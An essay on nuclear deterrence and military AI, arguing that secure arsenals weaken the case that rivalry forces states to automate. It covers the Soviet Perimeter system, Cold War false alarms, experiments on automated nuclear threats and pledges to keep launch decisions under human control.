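War puts the strongest pressure on armies to adopt new methods, but countries with nuclear weapons rarely fight one another. Nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If their arsenals protect them from conquest even when their other forces fall behind, the argument that rivalry compels countries to delegate decisions to AI is weakest for the United States and China, whose rivalry worries writers on AI most.

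### The argument of Waltz and Jervis

Kenneth Waltz, whose comparison of states with firms underlies the compulsion argument, thought nuclear weapons free states from much of this competition. He argued this in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), and Robert Jervis defended a similar view in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). Scholars call this view the theory of the nuclear revolution.

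Nuclear powers are difficult to disarm. Warheads are easy to hide and so destructive that an attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of them, as Press (2023) explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. A state that tries to conquer a country with a second-strike capability therefore risks losing its own cities.

If both sides have this capability, neither can win an all-out war, in Jervis's strict sense that both would end up wishing they had made the concessions needed to avoid it. Britain and France, by contrast, came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than if they had let Hitler win, so it made sense for them to fight. An all-out nuclear war could also be over within hours, leaving no time to negotiate, and it could grow out of a small clash or a mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said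 "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word" after learning that an American spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error.

Waltz concludes that when neither side can disarm the other, comparing their forces becomes pointless. In 1906 the British battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete, because battleships have to fight one another. Missiles only have to survive and reach their targets, so a rival's better missile doesn't make an old one useless. A state can therefore decide how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack and ignore much of what its rivals build. Waltz quotes the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing as saying that France set its forces at the level that kept its deterrent credible, regardless of how the strategic situation developed elsewhere.

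Some made-up numbers show why a lag in conventional (non-nuclear) forces matters so little here. Suppose conquering a country is worth *V* to an attacker whose chance of winning the conventional war is *w*. If *r* is the risk of nuclear retaliation and *C* is the damage it would do, the attacker can expect to gain

*wV* − *rC*.

If victory is worth 100 to the attacker (*V*) and retaliation would do 10,000 in damage (*C*), a 1 percent risk of retaliation cancels out even a certain victory, since 1 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 0. Military AI could raise the attacker's chance of winning (*w*), but never above 1, so a retaliation risk above 1 percent makes attacking a net loss however far the defender's army lags. Waltz would add that this risk (*r*) rises as the attacker comes closer to winning. A nuclear power could therefore refuse to pay Hoffman's fixed cost of competing and still keep its independence.

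### Why nuclear powers kept racing

The United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons after each was able to retaliate, though by this reasoning they could have stopped. Lieber and Press (2021), summarizing their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* in the *Statecraft Series*, give three reasons. First, an arsenal that can survive an attack is hard to build, and the Soviet Union needed more than a decade of arms racing to do it. Second, a secure arsenal can become vulnerable again. Press writes that in some periods of the Cold War the United States was trailing all Soviet submarines, and that the Soviet Union often did not know which side was ahead at sea. Third, some countries use nuclear threats to deter conventional attacks. A threat to start a suicidal war over a border province is hard to believe, so these countries want more flexible nuclear forces, and their stronger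 rivals want the means to destroy those forces.

States also compete for things other than survival. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books that criticize the theory of the nuclear revolution, describes several such motives. Mark Bell argues that nuclear weapons free a state to pursue its ambitions abroad. Brendan Green argues that a military lead can divert a rival's resources and force it to adjust its strategy. Francis Gavin thinks few allies would have trusted American promises to defend them if Washington had accepted nuclear parity with Moscow. In his introduction to *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on Jervis's work, Gavin adds that without nuclear weapons the United States would hardly have guaranteed West Berlin, which lay 100 miles inside hostile territory. Nuclear weapons may therefore have caused the Berlin crisis, although they also kept it from becoming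 a war.

All four books nevertheless accept that nuclear weapons make major war between their owners less likely. They disagree about whether this allows states to relax. The answer depends partly on what those states want, because, in Rendall's terms, an arsenal can protect a state's existence without protecting its rank.

It also depends on whether the arms race was necessary. Jervis thought much of it came from applying ideas about earlier wars to nuclear weapons, as Nina Tannenwald explains in the same set of essays. If so, the arms race reflected officials' beliefs rather than their countries' needs. But the trailing of Soviet submarines is evidence that it wasn't all a mistake, because it gave Soviet officials good reason to worry.

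China's experience suggests that a nuclear power can lag behind its rivals without being attacked. For years its arsenal was small enough that a first strike might have destroyed it, and China said it did not need to be certain that it could retaliate. This carried some risk. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, though no attack came. China has since begun building a larger arsenal, and in 2022 the Pentagon expected it to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Press notes that this change came as China grew more powerful and more active abroad, which suggests that ambition was the motive. Fear of better American sensors and more accurate missiles would also explain it.

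### Fighting between India and Pakistan

Deterrence works less well when the prize is small. Suppose an attacker wants a disputed valley worth 5 and sees a 1 in 10,000 risk of nuclear retaliation, which would do 10,000 in damage. The expected damage is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, so attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 20 percent, and conventional strength matters again. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. When both sides feel sure that nobody will start a nuclear war, they may be more willing to fight a smaller one.

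Green writes in *The Revolution that Failed* that nuclear-armed states fought only two conventional wars with each other between 1945 and 2020. These are presumably the 1969 border clashes between China and the Soviet Union and the Kargil War of 1999. In the Kargil War, Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India drove them out without sending its own forces across the line. *Just Like Yesterday?* reports Bell's argument that a more robust nuclear posture had emboldened Pakistan.

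India has since become less restrained. In 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed a target in Pakistan itself. Tannenwald saw signs that both countries were adopting deliberate escalation as a strategy, which should be rare under the theory of the nuclear revolution.

The fighting of May 2025 went further. In April gunmen had killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist camps, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. India lost several aircraft in the operation. Both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the border. On 10 May India attacked air bases across Pakistan, and Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire the same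 day.

One of the bases, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during this conflict. He warns that autonomous weapons could carry out such attacks and provoke nuclear retaliation. India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills.

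India and Pakistan fought for four days in 2025, and neither tried to seize territory. In 1971, before either had tested a nuclear weapon, the Indian army invaded East Pakistan and took about 90,000 prisoners, and Pakistan lost more than half its population when the province became independent as Bangladesh. Waltz and Jervis would expect this contrast, but it doesn't prove that deterrence limited the fighting in 2025, because India had narrower aims that year and American diplomats were pressing both sides to stop.

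Waltz's predictions about this rivalry have a mixed record. He wrote that deterrence does not cover disputed territory, which fits Kashmir well, but nobody disputes that Punjab belongs to Pakistan. He also expected nuclear weapons to give Pakistan an alternative to a ruinous conventional arms race with India, but within months of the fighting, Pakistan raised its defense budget by about 20 percent and announced a new command for conventional missiles.

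A nuclear power that lags in military AI could still lose aircraft, bases and prestige. Short wars may even strengthen the case for automating air defense early, since four days of fighting leave little time for the kind of adaptation seen in Ukraine. But these losses would not threaten the state's existence, and they give it no obvious reason to let software decide whether to escalate. An Indian or Pakistani leader who wanted to strike an air base without starting a nuclear war would have strong reason to choose the targets personally.

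### Horowitz on confidence and AI

Nuclear weapons may make it less dangerous for a state to lag in conventional forces, but they may also tempt some states to automate their nuclear forces. Michael Horowitz examines this temptation in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He uses "strategic stability" to mean that neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis, so war comes only if somebody deliberately chooses it.

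He argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A government that expects its weapons to survive can take time to check a warning, while one that expects to lose them in the first minutes gains more from speed, even at some loss of reliability. A government in the second position might cut the number of officers who check an early-warning system, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or bombers, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. Early-warning software is especially risky because developers have to train it on simulated data, as there is no large record of real nuclear attacks.

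Horowitz adds that the danger changes across three periods of a technology's life, as users' trust in it diverges from its actual performance.

In the first, people trust the technology more than it deserves. They accept false warnings, or believe that AI surveillance has given them an advantage in a crisis when it hasn't. Horowitz gives the example of the American Patriot air-defense system, which misidentified aircraft in 2003, leading to deaths by friendly fire.

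Later the technology improves, but people distrust it because of earlier accidents and disappointments. In the American Civil War, Union generals kept muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loaders were mature, which probably hurt their army. In the nuclear case, officers might reject software that could expose a false alarm or give leaders more time to think. Horowitz accepts that slightly too much distrust may be useful here, as a hedge against automation bias.

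In the third period, people learn from experience to trust AI about as much as its performance warrants. Training can help them reach this point sooner, since Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it.

These periods matter to the compulsion argument because, in the first one, rivalry may make a government feel forced to adopt a system that would not help it.

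Horowitz names North Korea, and "even Pakistan", as countries that might find automation more tempting because they see their arsenals as highly vulnerable. Russia fits the thesis less well because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world, yet it has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and has talked of uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's conventional weakness relative to the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He adds that autocrats may also like systems that cannot disobey them.

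The thesis is plausible, but Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence to test it does not yet exist. Confidence is also hard to observe. If researchers inferred a government's lack of confidence from its risky use of AI, the thesis could never be disproved. A fair test would have to measure confidence separately, for example by how many missile submarines a country keeps at sea.

The United States fits this pattern so far. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. They list the Pentagon's priorities as planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Kimball partly disagrees and describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to bring AI into both nuclear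 command and conventional forces.

That list also limits what deterrence can explain. The United States has one of the most secure arsenals and is still among the keenest adopters of AI for conventional war, so avoiding conquest can hardly be its motive. Rank, commitments to allies and the hope of cheaper victories are better explanations, and they leave Washington more choice than the strongest version of the compulsion argument allows.

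### Whether AI could expose submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence would no longer reliably protect a great power if AI let a rival find and destroy its nuclear weapons. Falling behind in conventional forces or technology could then threaten its survival.

More accurate missiles have already made fixed targets less safe. Press has estimated that two American warheads aimed at a hardened Russian missile silo had a 79 percent chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance today. In an attack on 100 silos, this would cut the average number of surviving silos from 21 to 4. Mobile launchers and submarines rely on hiding, and AI could help an attacker find them in vast amounts of data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors.

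An attacker's strikes must be extremely reliable, though, because a few surviving weapons could destroy several of its cities. If each strike succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying the whole arsenal is the chance of destroying one weapon raised to the power of the number of weapons.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 20 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
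|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 96% | 44% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Small arsenals are much more vulnerable, which supports Horowitz's concern about North Korea. But attacks on hidden weapons tend to succeed or fail together. A single breakthrough in detection could expose a whole fleet of submarines, and Press warns that the fleet's owner might not notice that it had been exposed. One good decoy could likewise save every launcher. Missile defenses also help an attacker by intercepting some of the weapons that survive its strike.

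Horowitz doubts that AI alone will enable an attacker to destroy mobile missile launchers on land. The attacker has to track launchers across a whole country at once, relay their positions and strike before they move. A truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour covers about 13 kilometers during a 20-minute missile flight. Updating the missile's target in flight would help, but Press explains that the United States generally avoids making its nuclear weapons depend on outside signals, partly because an enemy might corrupt those signals. Conventional weapons can receive such updates, so drones that stay near the launchers may be the greater danger.

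The obstacles to monitoring submarines are mainly physical. Small underwater vehicles have little power, and communicating through seawater is difficult. Horowitz thinks that monitoring even British or Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

The blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests a way around these limits. AI could speed up research and so help a country design and build the missing sensors and defenses. Horowitz grants that the risks would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. Experts have underestimated AI progress before. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers estimated, on average, that an algorithm able to do mathematical research was about 45 years away. By 2026, AI systems were proving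 famous conjectures. But unlike a proof, a network of ocean sensors has to be physically built and tested, which would take years even if AI designed it overnight.

Most evidence about today's nuclear forces is secret. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argue that technological change is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. A reviewer on ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objects that their submarine data come from the Cold War. Data on how vulnerable Soviet submarines were then don't establish how vulnerable submarines are now. The reviewer also thinks the paper could lead readers to overestimate how easily sensors can find mobile launchers.

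Press argues that AI will make the people who operate nuclear forces less confident in them, and says that even skeptics who think AI may be just as useful for deception as for detection concede this. If Horowitz is right that confidence drives behavior, AI could restore some of the pressure on great powers before it can reliably find a submarine. For example, American efforts to track North Korean launchers might push North Korea toward automatic retaliation.

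Automation is only one possible response. Press thinks countries can still build a secure deterrent without relying on launch on warning, or firing before the enemy's missiles land. He recommends a mix of forces, such as submarines, mobile missiles and aircraft in hardened shelters, so that an attacker has to solve several problems at once. Britain relies on submarines alone, but it could afford to add another kind of force if it began to doubt them. North Korea would find this harder because it has much less money and fewer places to hide its forces.

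### States without nuclear protection

Well over a hundred states have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that has promised to use them in their defense. Most are in little danger of conquest, because their borders are settled and their neighbors peaceful. The exceptions include Ukraine, Georgia and Taiwan, which has had no defense treaty with the United States since 1980.

Nuclear deterrence can make states without its protection less safe, because it also protects their attackers. Russia's arsenal is one reason NATO has sent Ukraine weapons but not troops, and *Just Like Yesterday?* notes that some scholars think nuclear weapons emboldened Russia to invade. Ukraine therefore has to rely on its conventional forces, and its government has far more reason than France's to try anything that might improve them, including autonomous drones. Ukraine still has a chance in this contest, since Russia's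 nuclear weapons did not deter it from occupying part of the Kursk region in 2024 or attacking Russian bombers in 2025.

A nuclear ally gives a state some protection, though less than its own nuclear weapons would. Waltz thought West Europeans worried too much about whether the United States would risk its own cities for theirs, because even the possibility that it would was enough to deter Moscow. Looser ties have protected states less well. Jervis points out that Vietnam conquered Cambodia despite China's backing for it, and that China then attacked Vietnam despite its alliance with the Soviet Union. Even a formal guarantee like Denmark's looks weaker after President Trump's threats over Greenland. If European governments doubt that Washington would defend them, they could strengthen their own armies, with or without AI, or seek protection from France and Britain.

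## Why nuclear powers kept human authority over launch

The decision to launch nuclear weapons was the one that rivalry was most likely to force governments to hand to machines. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared an attack that could destroy its missiles and kill its leaders within half an hour, and a computer could have ordered retaliation faster than any president. Yet as far as outsiders know, neither country let a machine make that decision alone, although the Soviet Union came close to doing so.

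### Minutes to decide

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch within about a minute, but officers then have to check the warning, reach the president and explain the options. Once the president decides, crews need time to receive the order and launch their missiles. If checking takes 4 minutes, briefing the president 6 and launching 10, the president has about 10 minutes to think during a land-based attack and none if a submarine's missile lands after 12 minutes. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide whether to "unleash Armageddon".

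These deadlines apply only to a government that wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. A government with missiles on submarines at sea can launch them afterward, provided somebody is left to give the order.

Nuclear forces also have to meet two conflicting requirements. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Requiring two officers to turn their keys together makes an unauthorized launch harder, but it also lets one officer block a launch the president has ordered. A machine with standing instructions would retaliate even if every leader were dead, but a faulty sensor could make it start a war.

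Both superpowers automated much of the work that came before and after a decision to launch. American computers combined reports from satellites and radars and sent warnings to several headquarters at once. From the 1960s until 1991, the United States also kept rockets that could broadcast launch orders from high above the earth if an attack had destroyed the radio stations on the ground. Soviet equipment could carry an order from Moscow to the launchers with little human help. But people judged whether a warning was real and decided how to respond.

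### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union went furthest toward automatic retaliation with Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles, fired from submarines or from the new launchers in West Germany, could kill them before they gave an order. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the central part of the system, and other accounts add the first and last steps.

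1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on.
2. Sensors for radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a working link to the leadership. If it does, the leaders decide what to do.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and passes launch authority to lower-ranking officers in a protected bunker.
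5. If those officers go ahead, they launch command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

In a test in November 1984, the signal from a command rocket launched a missile at the Baikonur range in Kazakhstan.

Perimeter therefore determined whether a nuclear attack had taken place and whether the leaders were dead, but left the decision to fire to a crew. It is hard to say how free that crew would have been. Officers who had trained for this situation and knew the system had already confirmed an attack might have felt there was nothing left to decide.

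Former Soviet officials also gave conflicting accounts after the Cold War. Some described a version that needed no crew, while others said that commanders had considered this design and rejected it. It is also uncertain whether the system ran all the time or only in crises. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still on duty, but Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

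Perimeter, the most famous example of nuclear automation, was meant to spare leaders from having to decide quickly, according to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it. A general secretary who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The secrecy around Perimeter fits this account, since a system the Americans had not heard of could not deter them but could still reassure Soviet leaders.

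### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning center in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had got into the live system. Fighter jets took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

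On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed incoming submarine-launched missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers again found that the sensors had detected nothing. A cheap computer chip had failed and was replacing zeros with twos. The same fault recurred three days later.

The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. It had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the glow of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a report from him could have led Soviet leaders to order retaliation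 at once, though several more people would have had to believe the warning first.

A computer with authority to launch on satellite or radar warnings might have started a war in at least one of these cases. Perimeter would not have done so, because it waited for actual explosions.

More reliable technology would help less than one might expect, because real attacks are so rare. Let *a* be the chance of a real surprise attack in a given year and *f* the number of serious false alarms a year. If the system detects every real attack, the chance that a particular alarm is real is roughly

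*a*/(*a* + *f*).

If the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 per year and there is one false alarm every two years, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.001/0.501, or 0.2 percent. If engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, it would rise only to 0.001/0.006, or about 17 percent. But during a two-week crisis in which the chance of attack is 1 percent, an alarm from the original equipment would be real about one time in three. How much to trust a warning therefore depends heavily on the political situation, which satellites cannot observe.

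### Four explanations

One explanation for why people stayed in charge is that secure retaliatory forces made speed unnecessary, which fits Horowitz's argument about confidence and automation. This explains much of the outcome, but both superpowers clearly still valued speed, because they kept land-based missiles ready to launch on warning long after they had missile submarines. China fits the explanation less well. By Horowitz's reasoning, its small and vulnerable arsenal should have made faster systems tempting, but it stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles and so could not have launched quickly. It may also have lacked the sensors for a faster system.

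Fear of error is another explanation, and the false alarms gave leaders good reason for it. American officers look for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites that detect heat and radars that track objects, before treating an attack as real. If Soviet commanders did reject a Perimeter without a crew, that fits this explanation too. But leaders accepted other serious risks of error when they saw a military benefit. The United States kept bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board until crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material.

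Leaders may also have kept the launch decision to keep their power. In 1948 President Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. This motive explains distrust of officers better than distrust of machines, which do not have ambitions or lose their nerve. Kulveit and colleagues think obedience is part of AI's appeal to rulers. But a system that retaliates by itself takes away the ruler's most important choice, whether to retaliate at all.

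The explanation based on power also has to account for how much authority leaders gave away. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Eisenhower authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if the country came under attack and they could not reach him. A British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine with instructions on whether to retaliate. Only the prime minister knows the instructions, and the commander opens the letter only if an attack has destroyed the government.

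Such arrangements solve the same problem as Perimeter, because an enemy who kills the leaders still cannot count on escaping retaliation. No computer has to decide anything. An officer with authority to launch might misuse it or misread the situation, but can also notice that a war has not started, as Petrov did.

No single explanation fits all of this. Most plausibly, submarines and advance delegation gave governments most of the benefits of automatic launch, and the fear of error made automatic launch the least attractive way to get the rest. Rivalry forced both superpowers to find some way to retaliate after a surprise attack, but it did not dictate which one, as it would have to for the compulsion argument to hold.

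Defenders of that argument can answer that the computers of the 1980s were not good enough to tempt anyone, and that leaders will find a far more capable AI harder to refuse. This answer has some merit, since leaders should fear errors less as the machines make fewer of them. But a machine that launches missiles after sensing nuclear explosions does not need much intelligence, and Soviet engineers had nearly everything required to build one without a crew. A more serious concern is that the record consists mainly of one rivalry, which lasted about forty years and in which luck played some part.

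### The call for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published the article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". According to Schwartz and Horowitz, supporters of such proposals argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a country less time to respond, so a first strike is more likely to cripple its command system before it can retaliate. Supporters believe an automated system would make retaliation certain and so deter any rival that knew of it.

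Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, said within weeks that the United States did not need such a system. He was enthusiastic about military AI in general but made an exception for nuclear command. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) object that the system could malfunction and that an enemy, or a third party hoping to start a war between others, could hack it. They would rather strengthen the forces and communications that have to survive an attack.

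Lowther and McGiffin were right that the command system is more vulnerable than the weapons. American submarine crews need a code from outside before they can launch, so a strike that killed or cut off everyone able to send it could leave the submarines intact but unable to launch. The United States could fix this by giving the code to more people in more places, including commanders in the air, as it did in the Cold War. Delegating launch to AI would be necessary only if an attack could stop all of them from sending the code, and nobody has shown that hypersonic missiles could do that.

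### Automated threats in three experiments

Another possible reason to automate launch, besides surviving an attack, is to make threats more believable. Threats of nuclear war over a small prize are hard to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other may not believe him, but if he moves toward the edge, he makes an accident more likely for both, and his partner may give in. Handing the launch decision to a computer is a more extreme version of this, because the program will carry out the threat however disastrous the result.

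Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom, two on the public and one on members of Parliament. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people decide whether to launch, while in the other, Putin announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

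| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One, with milder wording | Both, in random order |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO acted? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes, by over 13 points | No, about 39 percent either way |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
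| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the ordinary threat. The description of the automated threat said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second experiment because it might have exaggerated the effect. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

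Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to work against Russia by making the public more afraid of the country and more supportive of military spending and of keeping British nuclear weapons. They found no significant difference in any of these attitudes in the first experiment, perhaps because an ordinary nuclear threat had already alarmed people about as much as possible.

Oddly, the politicians thought Russia no more likely to use nuclear weapons under the automated threat, yet were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and preferred not to take the risk. They may also have felt that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are guesses made after the fact. The nine-point difference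 amounts to only about ten of the 117 politicians, and because each politician read both versions, the contrast may have prompted some to answer differently.

The experiments are decent evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat somewhat more frightening. They are weaker evidence about whether a leader would want to automate, because they measure only how the target reacts. Suppose the target backs down half the time when the threat is ordinary and 59 percent of the time when it is automated. If the target defies an ordinary threat, the leader can still decide not to launch, but an automated system would launch in the 41 percent of cases where the target defies it. Automation would raise the chance of success by nine percentage points while creating a 41 percent chance of nuclear war.

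A leader would do better to claim that he had automated the launch while secretly keeping control of it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that states would have an incentive to bluff, and that an honest state could hardly prove its claim without showing a rival its source code. In the experiments, intelligence agencies removed any doubt about whether the claim was true. Schwartz and Horowitz argue, however, that a threat can work even if the target sees only a reasonable chance that it is real, and that governments caught bluffing would find it harder to bluff again.

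Automating launch to coerce a rival also fits poorly with the argument that states are compelled to automate. In the scenario, Russia automates to keep land it has seized, and it could avoid the whole danger by not invading. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe more desperate cases, such as a country that is losing a conventional war or one that fears a stronger rival will kill its leaders in a first strike. A government in either position would feel real pressure to automate, though a leader who feared for his life could still delegate launch authority to officers, as Eisenhower did.

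### What governments have promised

In 2022 France, Britain and the United States jointly promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

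The American-Chinese wording is narrower than that of the 2022 statement. If a president ordered retaliation after software identified an attack, with no analyst checking the software's work, a person would still have made the decision, as Biden and Xi required. The 2022 statement would arguably rule this out, because nobody would have controlled the action that informed the decision. Neither text is a treaty or provides for inspections.

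American law adds little so far. The defense act for fiscal 2025 states a policy that AI should not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action, but it attaches no penalty. In 2023 a group of Democrats and one Republican sought an outright ban on AI launch decisions, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put one into its defense bill for fiscal 2027. Liang points out that the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill about a week earlier. Congress had still not enacted the defense bill when a new House text appeared on 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

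The UN General Assembly first took up the question in 2025. In a resolution of 1 December, it demanded human control and oversight of the systems used to command nuclear weapons and transmit orders, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. None of the nine nuclear powers voted for the resolution. According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted in favor, 9 voted against and 44 abstained.

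| Country | Public position on human control | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 statement, 2024 understanding with China | Against |
| Britain and France | 2022 statement | Against |
| China | 2024 understanding with the United States | Abstained |
| Russia | No comparable pledge on AI, though its doctrine reserves the decision for the president | Against |
| India | No comparable pledge on AI, though its doctrine reserves the decision for civilian leaders | Abstained |
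| Pakistan | No comparable pledge on AI, though a council led by the prime minister holds authority | Abstained |
| Israel | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Against |
| North Korea | A 2022 law orders an automatic strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command | Against |

The most likely explanation for these votes is that most of the nuclear powers accept a human decision to launch but want to remain free to choose the software that supports it. The votes do not show that they want machines to launch their weapons. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command systems, and that China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan objected that the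 resolution ignored other nuclear risks from AI and the differences between countries' command systems.

The American position has also hardened on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of a "global governance regime" that would centralize control over the technology. The United States had not withdrawn its 2022 and 2024 promises, but it was evidently less willing to make new ones.

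North Korea's law is the clearest exception. It calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. North Korea has not explained whether "automatically" refers to a computer or to standing orders for officers. The difference might not matter much to a rival planning to kill Kim Jong Un, since either would threaten retaliation after his death, but it would matter a great deal in a false alarm.

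Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding treaty against automated launch, which signatories would also write into their own laws. They concede that compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify, but governments may still find it easier to give up automatic launch than autonomous drones. If a country's missiles can survive an attack, it loses little by keeping its promise while a rival cheats, because the rival's automatic retaliation mainly endangers those who attack it or set it off by mistake. This reasoning would not hold if the rival used its automated system for coercion.

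### AI around a human decision

A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons depends on what the warning system reports and on the options that planners have prepared. AI could shape both while leaving the final decision to the president.

Some of this work has begun. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect a failing sensor. Software that detects such failures might have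 caught the faulty chip in 1980 before any bomber crew started its engines.

Such tools could make a human decision better informed and less hurried. If AI cut the time needed to check a warning from four minutes to one, the president would have three more minutes to decide, provided that officials did not plan for a faster launch instead.

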